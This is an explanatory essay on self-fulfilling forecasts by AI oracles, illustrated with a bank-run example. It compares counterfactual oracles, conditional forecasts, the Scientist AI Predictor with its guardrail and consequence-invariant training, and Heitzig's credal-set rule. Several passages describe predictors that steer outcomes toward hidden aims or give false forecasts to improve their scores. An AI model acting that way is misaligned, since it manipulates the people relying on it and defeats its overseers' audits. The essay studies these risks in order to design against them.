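When there are several fixed points, the belief module can forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system a counterfactual oracle. After it answers, a random device occasionally triggers an "erasure", in which nobody sees the answer. An automatic system then stores the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read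 its answer.

The answer therefore affects the reward only when it cannot affect the event. This restores the condition that proper scoring rules require, so the best-scoring answer is the baseline. There is only one baseline, however many fixed points g has. The oracle also gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it earns no reward when anyone reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the others. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Its self-consistent forecast was 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In this experiment the design removed the incentive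 to manipulate but made the forecasts that people read less accurate. There was no choice between fixed points to remove, because the slope was only 0.6 and each company therefore had just one self-consistent forecast.

The bank example involves such a choice. If the baseline probability of a run is 0.5, the oracle outputs 0.5, but once the depositors read this, the probability becomes 0.485. The prediction is therefore correct only if it stays secret.

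Heitzig objects that this is the wrong world to ask about. People who ask an oracle a question know they will read the answer, so they are never in the situation it describes. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, they can't learn from the forecast what will happen to them.

One defence is that people sometimes want a forecast that their own reaction will falsify. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions that ask an oracle to identify future risks. In the example of the town with the levee, the residents repair nothing if nobody warns them, and the chance of a flood is 0.8. A counterfactual oracle therefore answers 0.8, the residents start repairs, and the chance falls to 0.32. The town is then worth 68, compared with 50 after the only self-consistent forecast, 0.5.

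Both points are right, but they apply to different users. The town's residents need to know what will happen if they do nothing, whereas an insurer who sets premiums after the forecast is public needs the probability that results from it. The design also doesn't make a forecast harmless. If the bank's baseline were 0.7, publishing that figure would raise the probability of a run to 0.715, and depositors would bear the added risk even though nobody chose it.

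The training method limits what people can ask. If they want to know whether a medical treatment will work, they have to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, or the automatic system has nothing to score. They also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this and forecast what will happen once people have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that needs no real erasures, because they happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. The quality of its answers depends on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

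Sometimes an ordinary oracle would give the same answer as a counterfactual one. Suppose people ask which of several shares will rise most this week. If the oracle's answer only boosts a share that would have risen most anyway, its influence doesn't change which answer is right. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions for an ordinary oracle are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

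### Forecasts conditional on the response

A prediction usually affects an event through someone's response to it. If the predictor gives a separate forecast for each possible response, the choice of response no longer makes any of them wrong. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. No single forecast is self-consistent, because a forecast of 90 per cent leads to extra care and a forecast of 20 per cent does not. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 per cent, which leaves the patient without extra care.

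Two conditional forecasts of a patient's risk of death, 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, would both be true whatever the hospital decided. The hospital could compare them and provide the care. But a predictor that maximises its score can do better by giving a false forecast. Under squared error, an accurate forecast has an expected loss of 0.16 if the patient gets extra care and 0.09 if not, because a 90 per cent risk leaves less uncertainty about the outcome than a 20 per cent risk. If the predictor reports that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, the hospital withholds the care, and nobody can check the false forecast against an outcome.

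Decision markets have the same weakness. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove it if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. A rule that gave higher scores when patients survived could avoid the problem, but its designers would have to write their goals into the predictor's reward, which separate modules were supposed to make unnecessary. Occasional random choices would help, as they do in decision markets, but Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a very bad option, and that if the probability of taking it is very small, the predictor needs a very large amount of training data.

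Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and giving each one its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. For each option, the hospital takes the most favourable forecast from any predictor, then picks the option that looks best. If two predictors both forecast that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, either can improve its score by switching to the honest forecast of 20 per cent. The hospital then provides the care, and the honest predictor has an expected loss of 0.16 against about 0.72 for the other, a lead of about 0.56. Understating the risk without extra care fails too. If one predictor puts that risk at only 5 per cent and another puts it at 90 per cent, the hospital withholds the care and the second predictor scores better.

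A forecaster no longer gains by steering the hospital towards the more predictable option, because doing so improves both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. Hudson proves that honest forecasting by everyone is an equilibrium and that the hospital takes its best option in every equilibrium. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate, and models that had already learned to manipulate unlearned it faster with this training than when Hudson only removed the incentive.

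The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and it gives predictors only a weak reason to be honest about options the hospital doesn't take. The reward for honesty also disappears if the predictors are copies that always give identical answers, because each then scores zero whatever it reports.

If the predictors are honest, the hospital's wish to save lives affects its choices only through its decision rule, so beliefs and goals are separate again. Conditional forecasts would help the bank's depositors less. A regulator could ask how likely a run is with and without a deposit guarantee, but the depositors' response to a forecast is the run itself, so they would learn nothing from a forecast conditional on a run.

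### One model for opposite goals

Schools use predictions of which students will drop out to decide whom to help. If the help works, the predictions look wrong afterwards. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, instead have the predictor estimate the probability of an outcome for a given person and a given decision. Someone with a goal can then use these probabilities to compare the decisions.

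One such model can serve opposite goals. In a simplified example, people are of type x = +1 or −1, the available decisions are d = +1 or −1, and the outcome occurs with probability ½ + 0.3xd. A decision-maker who wants the outcome chooses d = x and gets it 80 per cent of the time. One who wants to prevent the outcome uses the same model but chooses d = −x, which reduces its probability to 20 per cent.

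Kim and Perdomo use the term "performative omnipredictor" for a model that supports good decisions for a collection of goals. They prove that one exists for any collection of bounded loss functions, even if some of the losses reward opposite outcomes. Its complexity depends on how complex the goals and the competing decision rules are, not on how complex people's real reactions are. Engineers can train one with standard methods on data from a trial that assigned decisions at random. The form of the model still matters. In the example above, a simple logistic regression that adds separate effects of x and d finds no effect of either and predicts ½ for everybody, which helps neither decision-maker.

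This is the clearest positive result about separation, because the belief module can finish its work before anyone picks a goal. But the guarantee covers only the set of goals the designers had in mind during training. It also ensures good decisions but not honest announcements, so a system that must be honest needs another rule about what it may announce.

### Reporting the whole reaction function

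For the bank, the belief module can report the whole function g, which gives, for example, a run probability of 0.2 after an announcement of 0.2, 0.485 after 0.5, and 1 after 1. Each of these statements is true or false regardless of which announcement anyone makes, so evidence can settle them all. Another part of the system uses the function to choose an announcement. If an engineer reverses that part's goal, the announcement may change from 0.2 to 1, but the belief module's report stays the same and is still correct.

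This is the most general of these designs, since the baseline and the conditional forecasts are also predictions of what would follow from a given action. Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) also starts from a map of reactions, but a FixDT agent has to believe the number it selects. Here the prediction module needs no belief about the run until another part has chosen an announcement, and it can then get the right probability from g.

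However, the function has to stay inside the system. If the depositors saw the whole table, they would react to it, and g describes only their reactions to single numbers.

The Predictor at the core of the Scientist AI programme, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, follows this plan. Bengio and colleagues treat the forecast the system releases as a variable in the world, distinct from the Predictor's own estimate. They require the Predictor to answer questions about interventions, such as how likely a bank run would be if someone set the released forecast to 0.8.

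Setting a forecast is different from learning what it was. Someone who learns that a good forecaster announced 0.8 may infer that the bank has made bad loans. If they instead set the forecast to 0.8 by hand, they learn nothing about the loans and should change only their expectations about what happens next. The paper therefore requires interventions on the forecast to affect the Predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

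Because the Predictor answers questions of this kind, it has a unique training target, the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities implied by a prior and a fixed set of data. This target exists whether g has one fixed point, several or none. The consistency condition, g(p) = p, applies only at the last step, when a separate layer selects what to release. If several forecasts satisfy the condition, that layer selects among them by explicit, audited criteria.

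Heitzig describes a similar division, in which a network predicts the reaction to each possible report and a separate search finds the report to make. Designers can then train the network for accuracy alone, as long as no training signal runs back through the search.

If no forecast passes, the releasing layer can pick the one that comes closest, but this isn't always safe. In Hudson's hospital example, the forecast with the smallest gap is 70 per cent, which misses the true risk by 20 percentage points and leaves the patient without extra care. The Predictor would have the information that extra care reduces the risk to 20 per cent, but a releasing layer that chose only by the gap would not use it.

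### Training that ignores consequences

Separating the modules would achieve little if training taught the Predictor to distort its estimates to make the releasing layer produce particular outcomes. The paper therefore prohibits any training signal that depends on the effects of deployment. Engineers may not even choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their errors after deployment, since that would favour versions that make the world easier to predict. If records of deployment's effects become available later, engineers may add them as ordinary observations to the data for a new training run.

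The paper also states this requirement mathematically, in terms of relabelling possible futures. A permitted relabelling leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities of all events. Training is "consequence-invariant" if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, so it cannot favour one outcome over an equally probable counterpart. The Bayesian posterior has the corresponding symmetry.

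A random walk shows what the symmetry excludes. A point on the number line moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor forecasts the probability that the next step goes right. The actual probability then equals the released forecast, except that it can't fall below 1/4 or rise above 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent.

A predictor with a hidden aim could exploit this freedom. To bring the point to +10, it would forecast 3/4 whenever the point was left of +10 and 1/4 whenever it was right of +10. All of its forecasts would be accurate, and the point would move towards +10 by an average of half a step per turn.

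Swapping left and right throughout the future is a permitted relabelling in this example, so an invariant predictor's forecasts at any position z and its mirror image −z must add up to 1. The steering predictor forecasts 3/4 at both +5 and −5, which adds up to 1.5, so the symmetry rules it out.

The symmetry can't exclude steering towards a target that is its own mirror image. For example, a predictor that steers the point towards 0 forecasts 1/4 at +5 and 3/4 at −5, which the symmetry permits because the two add up to 1. The strength of the protection also depends on how many relabellings exchange the target for a different outcome, and on whether the Predictor's query language can express them. The paper does not analyse how often real situations meet these conditions.

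In the bank example, swapping "run" and "no run" would turn the fixed points 0.2, 0.6 and 1 into 0.8, 0.4 and 0, which belong to a different reaction function. The swap therefore isn't a symmetry of the bank and gives no reason to prefer any one of the three announcements. Invariance is also hard to check from a system's behaviour. The paper imposes it on the training process, even though a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors.

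### Reactions that nobody has observed

All the designs that use g have the same difficulty learning it as the FixDT agent because, as Heitzig points out, an outcome can be observed only for the report that an oracle actually makes.

Past data may not help even if they contain many different forecasts. Suppose a predictor has always announced 0.8 for banks with bad loans and 0.2 for sound ones. Runs were common after 0.8, but the records can't show whether the loans or the announcements caused them. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem arises in general when the forecast is a fixed function of the features that engineers record, because the data then never show the same kind of bank with two different forecasts.

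They also identify conditions under which the effect can be recovered. The predictor may be partly random, so that similar banks receive different forecasts. Its forecasts may be discrete, so that two nearly identical banks on either side of a rounding threshold receive different numbers. Or the forecasts may depend on the features in a more complicated way than the outcomes do, which lets a statistician separate the influence of the forecasts from that of the features. All these methods require engineers to record the forecasts along with the outcomes, which they often fail to do.

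Deliberate experiments are more reliable but can be expensive. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning one of two predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If the outcome has probability a after one prediction and b after the other, they estimate that each group needs at least

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases for a standard test at the 5 per cent level. The number grows without limit as a and b approach each other. To distinguish the bank's baseline of 0.5 from the 0.485 that follows an announcement of 0.5, each group would need about 8,500 banks. Even then the test would miss the effect about half the time, since the expected difference only just reaches the threshold for significance.

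Large effects are easy to detect but may be unethical to test. By the same formula, about three banks per group would be enough to distinguish the effect of announcing 0.2 from that of announcing 1. But every bank in the group where 1 is announced would fail, including any that would have survived without the experiment. Randomisation may also change the reaction it is meant to measure, since depositors have no reason to trust a number they know is random.

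The releasing layer has to know where g crosses the diagonal, so evidence that an effect exists is not enough. Between 0.2 and 0.6, g(p) is at most 2.5 percentage points below p. If the module's estimate of g were 2.5 points too high throughout, the crossings at 0.2 and 0.6 would disappear, and the only self-consistent forecast would appear to be that a run is certain. The system would then be in the same trap as the FixDT agent with the false hypothesis.

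Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases to the training data in which forecasts affect outcomes, so that the Predictor can learn about such effects in general. They also assume that the mechanisms behind future events were also behind some past ones. A Predictor could then estimate the reaction to an unprecedented announcement from, say, earlier reactions to rumours and newspaper reports. The assumption is reasonable for physical laws but less secure for depositors, who may never have encountered a forecaster they trust this much and who will change how they react as they learn its habits.

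Experiments are easier with a separate releasing layer than with a FixDT agent, which can't announce 0.2 without believing it. The layer could announce 0.2 at a few banks while the Predictor kept its own estimate of what would follow, and the Predictor would then correct that estimate using the results. During the experiment, though, the system would give depositors a number that was wrong by its own Predictor's estimate.

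## Selection rules written by the designer

Suppose a predictor can correctly predict how depositors would react to every possible announcement, and a separate releasing layer has calculated that forecasts of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 would each prove accurate if released. The designer still has to write a rule for which one the layer releases. The rule could pick the accurate forecast that does the least harm, follow a formula that ignores harm and benefit, or leave the decision to people.

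### Releasing the least harmful forecast

The Scientist AI programme assigns this choice to the releasing layer. Under Requirement 5.19 of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, every selection made outside the Predictor must follow explicit, audited criteria. This includes deciding whether to release an answer, breaking ties between self-consistent forecasts, and choosing between other internally coherent outputs. If the system favours some outcomes over others, an auditor should be able to find that preference in a written rule without searching the Predictor's weights.

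The paper lists acceptable selection criteria. Some concern the Predictor itself: its training loss, its calibration on the training data and its results on a fixed set of tests. Another is a forecast's residual, the gap between the forecast and the probability the event would have if the forecast were released. The layer may also use the Predictor's estimates of how likely each release is to cause harm.

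Most of these criteria can't decide between the bank's three forecasts. The Predictor's training loss, calibration and test results are the same whichever forecast the layer releases, and the residual is zero for all three. Rounding can make the residuals differ, because the paper's design stores released probabilities as binary fractions strictly between 0 and 1. With eight bits, the closest available numbers to the three fixed points are about 0.1992, 0.6016 and 0.9961. Of these, 0.6016 has the smallest residual, by less than a millionth. A layer that used residuals alone would therefore release a number next to the tipping point because of rounding, not because of anything about the bank.

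The paper's example of a rule based on harm estimates is to prefer the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted probability of a harmful event H, where the designer defines H. In the bank example, H is a run. The layer finds every number that the Predictor would still output after that number was announced, and compares the predicted probabilities of a run in each case. These are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so it announces 0.2. Fixed-point decision theory would make the same choice with a utility function that depends only on whether a run occurs, but here the preference stays outside the module that forms beliefs.

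When the harm estimates are equal, the designer needs another rule to choose between the forecasts. If the designer had defined H as a death, and the bank's failure would kill nobody, all three forecasts would tie again.

If no forecast is self-consistent, the layer may release one that approximately minimises the residual, which can leave more than one forecast to choose from. In the example of the road builders who defeat every map, the event is certain after any forecast below 0.5 and impossible after any other. A forecast of 0.5 has a residual of 0.5 because the event never happens, and a forecast of 0.49 has a residual of 0.51 because it always does. A designer who cares whether the event happens should let the harm estimates decide between forecasts whose residuals are this close.

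### Comparing a forecast with silence

Before the layer releases the forecast it has chosen, it applies a test that Bengio and colleagues call a guardrail. It asks the Predictor for two probabilities of harm: r₁ if it releases the forecast, and r₀ if it reports only that it has no prediction. It then calculates how much the release would raise the log-odds of harm:

rise = ln(r₁ / (1 − r₁)) − ln(r₀ / (1 − r₀)).

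If the rise reaches a preset threshold α, the layer withholds the forecast, and the system can switch to a safe fallback.

Suppose silence would leave the risk of a run at 0.1. Announcing 0.2 changes the odds of a run from 1:9 to 1:4, which raises the log-odds by ln 2.25, or about 0.81. With a threshold of α = 0.5, the layer makes no announcement. With α = 1, it announces 0.2, and the expected value of the deposits falls from 90 to 80. The threshold determines how much extra risk the designer will accept to inform people. If silence would instead leave the risk at 0.5, announcing 0.2 lowers the log-odds by 1.39, and any threshold above zero allows the announcement.

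Using log-odds makes the guardrail strict about rare disasters. With α = 0.5, a release can multiply the odds of harm by at most about 1.65, so a risk of 10 per cent can rise to about 15 per cent, but a risk of 0.1 per cent only to about 0.165 per cent.

Small increases can also add up. Five announcements that each raise the log-odds by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but together they would raise a 10 per cent risk to about 45 per cent. The paper therefore sets a second limit on the combined effect of all releases, measured against never releasing anything. It calls a Predictor dangerous if the releases that pass its guardrail would together exceed this limit.

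The guardrail treats giving no forecast as the cautious option, and the paper warns that designers need a separate analysis where giving no forecast is itself risky. In Hudson's intensive care unit, the forecast with the smallest residual leaves the patient without extra care. If the hospital also withholds extra care when it gets no forecast, releasing the forecast doesn't raise the log-odds of death, so the guardrail allows it.

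Depositors who learn that the layer withholds harmful forecasts may conclude from its silence that the forecast would have alarmed them, and some will withdraw their money. The comparison is correct only if the Predictor includes this reaction when it estimates the risk after silence.

### Who defines harm, and who estimates it

In the paper, people define harm because the definition is a normative decision. They can write H in ordinary language, and the Predictor can allow for several readings of their wording. The paper leaves open whether designers will pick the right event. It concedes that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

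Defining H differently can reverse the choice. Suppose the bank is a fraud that attracts new savers every month. If H is a run, the layer announces 0.2 and the bank probably carries on. If H is new savers losing their money to the fraud, the layer announces 1, because an immediate collapse is the least harmful outcome.

Rubi and Johannes object to this kind of rule in general. People build oracles partly to avoid having to give a powerful system the right goal, but an oracle that picks whichever forecast is better for humanity needs such a goal. *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the programme by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, itself describes human values as hard to specify, open to revision and far from universally shared.

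The objection is correct, but the problem it brings back is smaller than the original. An agent with a badly specified goal can search for any action that serves it, whereas a releasing layer with a badly specified H can only pick the wrong forecast from a short list of accurate ones. A predictor without any rule might have announced the same forecast. In the bank example, though, the list includes a forecast that the bank is certain to fail.

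The Predictor also estimates the harm that its own forecasts would do. When H is the event being forecast, this estimate is not an independent check. A forecast of 0.2 is self-consistent only if the Predictor expects a 20 per cent chance of a run after releasing it, so the harm estimate equals the forecast. If the Predictor has misjudged the depositors, both numbers are wrong.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an earlier form of the design, in which a second instance of the system checks whether revealing an answer would cause harm. The second instance can't alter the answer, so concern about harm can't distort the forecast. This arrangement offers less protection against unintended errors, since two instances that learned from the same data will probably make the same mistakes.

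The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that systematically underestimates harm. The theorem groups all possible Predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. The probability is then at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

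The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and that C is modest because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. It measures neither. The argument about R is more convincing for an elaborate plot than for a bank run, which may need only one bad estimate. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as a small overestimate of the depositors' reactions that hides the fixed points at 0.2 and 0.6.

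### A rule that leaves nothing to choose

Heitzig wants to avoid asking which forecast is better, because an oracle could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to choose between self-consistent answers. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and that a formula fix this set in advance.

1. Let f(C) be the probability that the event has after the oracle reports the set C. If C contains a single number p, then f(C) is just g(p). If C is empty, the oracle has reported nothing, and f(C) is the baseline a.
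2. For any set C, collect the reactions to all of its subsets, including the empty set and C itself. Call this collection F(C).
3. Accept C only if F(C) = C. Every number in the report is then the reaction to some part of the report, and every such reaction is in the report.
4. Of all the sets that pass, report the smallest.

Requiring only that f(C) lie in C would be too weak to be useful, because the set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always satisfies that condition. The stronger condition also keeps the resulting probability in C when people consider only some of the numbers and react as if the oracle had reported only those.

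Using subsets also ensures that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because a larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any map with this property on a complete lattice has a smallest fixed point. A complete lattice here is a collection of sets in which every group of sets has a smallest set containing them all and a largest set contained in them all. The theorem applies even if f is not continuous, so a smallest acceptable set exists even when no single number is self-consistent.

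The report is never empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the baseline, which is the reaction to it, belongs to every acceptable answer. If nobody responds to the oracle, every reaction equals the baseline, and the oracle reports only that number, as an ordinary forecaster would.

To find the set, the oracle starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly. With a baseline of 0.5 at the bank, this gives first {0.5} and then {0.5, 0.485}. The next stage adds the reaction to 0.485, which is about 0.468, and the reaction to the pair. The numbers fall towards 0.2 without reaching it, so Heitzig works with closed sets, which include the limits of their members.

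The result can be untidy. Heitzig calculates it for the founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are the self-consistent answers and the baseline is 0.4. The example assumes that ambiguity unsettles her. If the report has midpoint m and runs over a width w, the chance of success is

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

so a wide report pulls the outcome towards 0.4. The smallest acceptable set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline lies below the tipping point at 0.8, and the reactions slide down from there.

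A founder could hardly use such an answer, so Heitzig proposes to allow only intervals. A theorem gives the report directly if g is continuous, g never falls as p rises, and an interval never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The report is then the smallest acceptable interval, which runs from the baseline a to the stable fixed point that the oracle would reach by starting at a and applying g repeatedly. The founder's reaction violates the third condition. The bank's g satisfies the first two, and depositors could well satisfy the third.

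| Baseline | Reported interval | Probability of a run after the report | Expected value of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.145 to 0.2 | 80 to 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.485 | 51.5 to 80 |
| 0.59 | 0.2 to 0.59 | 0.2 to 0.588 | 41.2 to 80 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 to 1 | 0.612 to 1 | 0 to 38.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.715 to 1 | 0 to 28.5 |

The last two columns are ranges because the theorem doesn't determine how people react to an interval. If depositors respond to the midpoint, a report of 0.2 to 0.5 makes the probability of a run about 0.33. If they respond to the upper end, the probability is 0.485. The report is correct in both cases because both probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.5.

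Heitzig considers ending the interval at the nearest stable fixed point instead, but rejects the idea because the founder might never reach that point. With a baseline of 0.6, she is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, but successive reactions would take her down to 0.1.

Another version treats all the equilibria alike. It reports the smallest acceptable set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the founder, this is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90, and if she heard it, her chance would be about 0.41. For the bank, it is the interval from 0.2 to 1, whether the baseline is 0.5 or 0.7. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision, since one commits the oracle to as little as possible and the other includes every equilibrium, whatever the baseline.

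### What the baseline decides

Heitzig offers the smallest set as a candidate for the tie-break in Requirement 5.19. The rule is deterministic, it treats an event and its opposite alike, and its only setting is the kind of set it allows. An oracle that follows it can't steer the depositors, because it has no options to choose between. This is clearly better than a predictor whose choice depends on where its training started, but the rule still selects which future the bank has.

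In the interval version, the baseline determines which equilibrium the oracle's report points to. A rumour that raises the baseline from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the report from "0.2 to 0.59" to "0.61 to 1". The designer's rule stops the oracle from choosing the equilibrium, but anyone who can spread such a rumour before the oracle reports can choose it instead, and the result will carry the oracle's authority.

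The designer also has to decide what counts as the oracle saying nothing. If the oracle didn't exist, the risk of a bank run might be 0.5. If depositors know that the oracle exists and see it decline to answer, the risk might be 0.7. Both are reasonable baselines, but they lead to opposite reports.

Other predictors further complicate the baseline. Rubi and Johannes point out that two oracles that take each other's forecasts into account can settle only on self-consistent forecasts, even if each forecasts as if nobody will see its own answer. In the bank example, if another trusted predictor has already announced that a run is certain, the probability of a run is 1 even if this predictor stays silent, and the smallest acceptable interval shrinks to the single value 1.

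The version that includes every equilibrium is much harder to manipulate through the baseline because its reports give the depositors very little information. After a report of "0.2 to 1", the probability of a run can be anywhere in that range, depending on how the depositors interpret the report. If they respond to the midpoint, they end up at the tipping point of 0.6, where the deposits are worth 40.

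Like a textbook belief module, the rule gives the same answer whether its designer wants to protect the depositors or ruin them, but that answer can still affect what happens.

Heitzig also acknowledges a practical mismatch, since the rule produces a set but the releasing layer in the Scientist AI design outputs one number. If the bank's insurer needs a single figure to set a premium, someone has to use another rule to pick it from the interval.

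### Showing people every accurate forecast

Demski suggested telling users when several predictions would each come true, and leaving important decisions to people. The designer then has to specify who sees the list of predictions and how they decide. At the bank, the layer would list the three accurate announcements and what the deposits would be worth after each. People acting for the depositors would presumably ask it to announce 0.2.

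This works only if the depositors don't see the list, because g covers only their reactions to single numbers. If they responded to the average of the three numbers, which is 0.6, the chance of a run would be 60 per cent. Even a depositor who prefers 0.2 has to guess which number the others will take seriously, and if she expects them to panic, she should withdraw first. Publishing the list can therefore create the coordination problem that a single trusted forecast would have solved.

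A designer could instead show the list privately to a regulator, which picks the number to release. The regulator can act quickly and take advice, but depositors may not know it has this power. If the regulator later reveals that an announcement of certain failure would have been just as accurate, depositors may trust the next announcement less. It would be safer to publish the selection rule in advance, as governments do with deposit insurance, and the list once the danger has passed.

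The bank is an easy case because nearly everyone involved wants it to survive. Suppose voters tend to join the likely winner of an election, so that forecasts of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for candidate A would each prove accurate if released. A's supporters want the layer to release 0.7, and B's supporters want 0.3. No definition of harm will satisfy both, and a vote on which forecast to release would amount to holding the election early. If 0.5 is the unstable forecast, a slight error followed by daily updates would move it towards 0.3 or 0.7, even though it looks like the fairest choice. Tossing a coin between 0.3 and 0.7 would be impartial and still produce an accurate forecast, but few voters would accept a coin toss that made one candidate the favourite. If the layer releases nothing, the result depends on what people already expected.

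Philosophers of science disagree about whether forecasters may steer people at all. *Performative Paternalism* describes critics who think that scientists owe society predictions as free as possible from their own values, and who see steering through models as "a serious threat to democratic decision making". The essay rejects their conclusion. The critics' case is strong against a forecaster who skews a number to produce a better result, but it is harder to apply to the bank, where each accurate number steers the depositors and silence affects them too. The critics can still demand that the forecaster not choose the number alone or in secret.

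*Performative Power in Science* examines how such power is distributed. It warns that uniform views can give predictors more power than their epistemic credentials justify, and suggests that the remedy may sometimes be more performative effects rather than fewer. One way to apply this would be to have several predictors compete for the public's trust. That would weaken each predictor's influence on depositors, but it could also reduce accuracy. If one predictor announces a 0.2 probability of a run, another announces 1, and depositors respond to the average, the actual probability is 0.6 and both forecasts are wrong, although either would have been right on its own.

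*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) argues that systems of this kind place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers. Dividing these responsibilities among them would suit the bank better than leaving them all to the designer. A legislature could define which harms count, a regulator could approve the threshold, and the developer would only have to implement them. People can't review each of the thousands of forecasts that a busy system might release in a day, so they would mostly have to set general rules and individually review only the few forecasts that could bring down a bank or swing an election.

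### Comparing the rules

The table assumes that the predictor has estimated the depositors' reactions correctly.

| Rule | What someone must specify | Who can audit it | Result at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the least harmful forecast | The harmful event and the guardrail's threshold | Anyone with access to the definition, the threshold and the logged harm estimates | Announces 0.2 unless the guardrail withholds it; deposits worth 80 after the announcement |
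| Report the smallest interval | What counts as silence, and that answers must be intervals | Anyone with the estimated reactions, who can recompute the answer | With a baseline of 0.5, deposits worth 51.5 to 80; with 0.7, worth 0 to 28.5 |
| Report the interval containing every equilibrium | The same, and that all equilibria count equally | The same | Reports 0.2 to 1; deposits worth 0 to 80 |
| Let people choose from the list | Who sees the list and how they decide | Anyone who can see the record of the options and the decision | Probably 0.2 if the depositors' representatives choose in private; unpredictable if the list is public |

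The least-harm rule does best for the depositors when silence would leave them near or above the tipping point, because it can announce 0.2 even if the baseline is 0.7. It also depends most on the designer's definition of harm, since a bad definition would make it announce 1 just as reliably. Heitzig's rule is the easiest to check and the hardest for the oracle to abuse, but it doesn't help depositors who start out frightened. The least-harm rule seems the better choice for a bank, where people broadly agree about what counts as harm. People don't agree about that in an election, so the case for a rule that takes no side is stronger there.

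The rules can also work together. Heitzig suggests giving the guardrail a set of harm probabilities instead of one estimate. The guardrail could release the forecast, withhold it or refer the decision to a person, depending on the highest probability in the set. People would review the cases where the harm estimates are too uncertain for the guardrail to decide alone.

An auditor can't judge any selection rule by the accuracy of the forecasts released under it, because a bad rule would produce equally accurate ones. King and Mertens, who study the ethics of prediction, argue that self-fulfilling prophecies lead to feedback loops because accountability fails and corrections therefore never happen. An audit of the bank's predictor would therefore have to examine the forecasts it could have released but didn't.

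Forecasts that were never announced have no outcomes to check, so the auditor has to rely on the Predictor's answers to questions such as "what would happen if you announced 0.2?" Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such questions accurately as an open problem. The auditor can use a log to prove that the layer released the lowest number on its list, but not that the list was complete.
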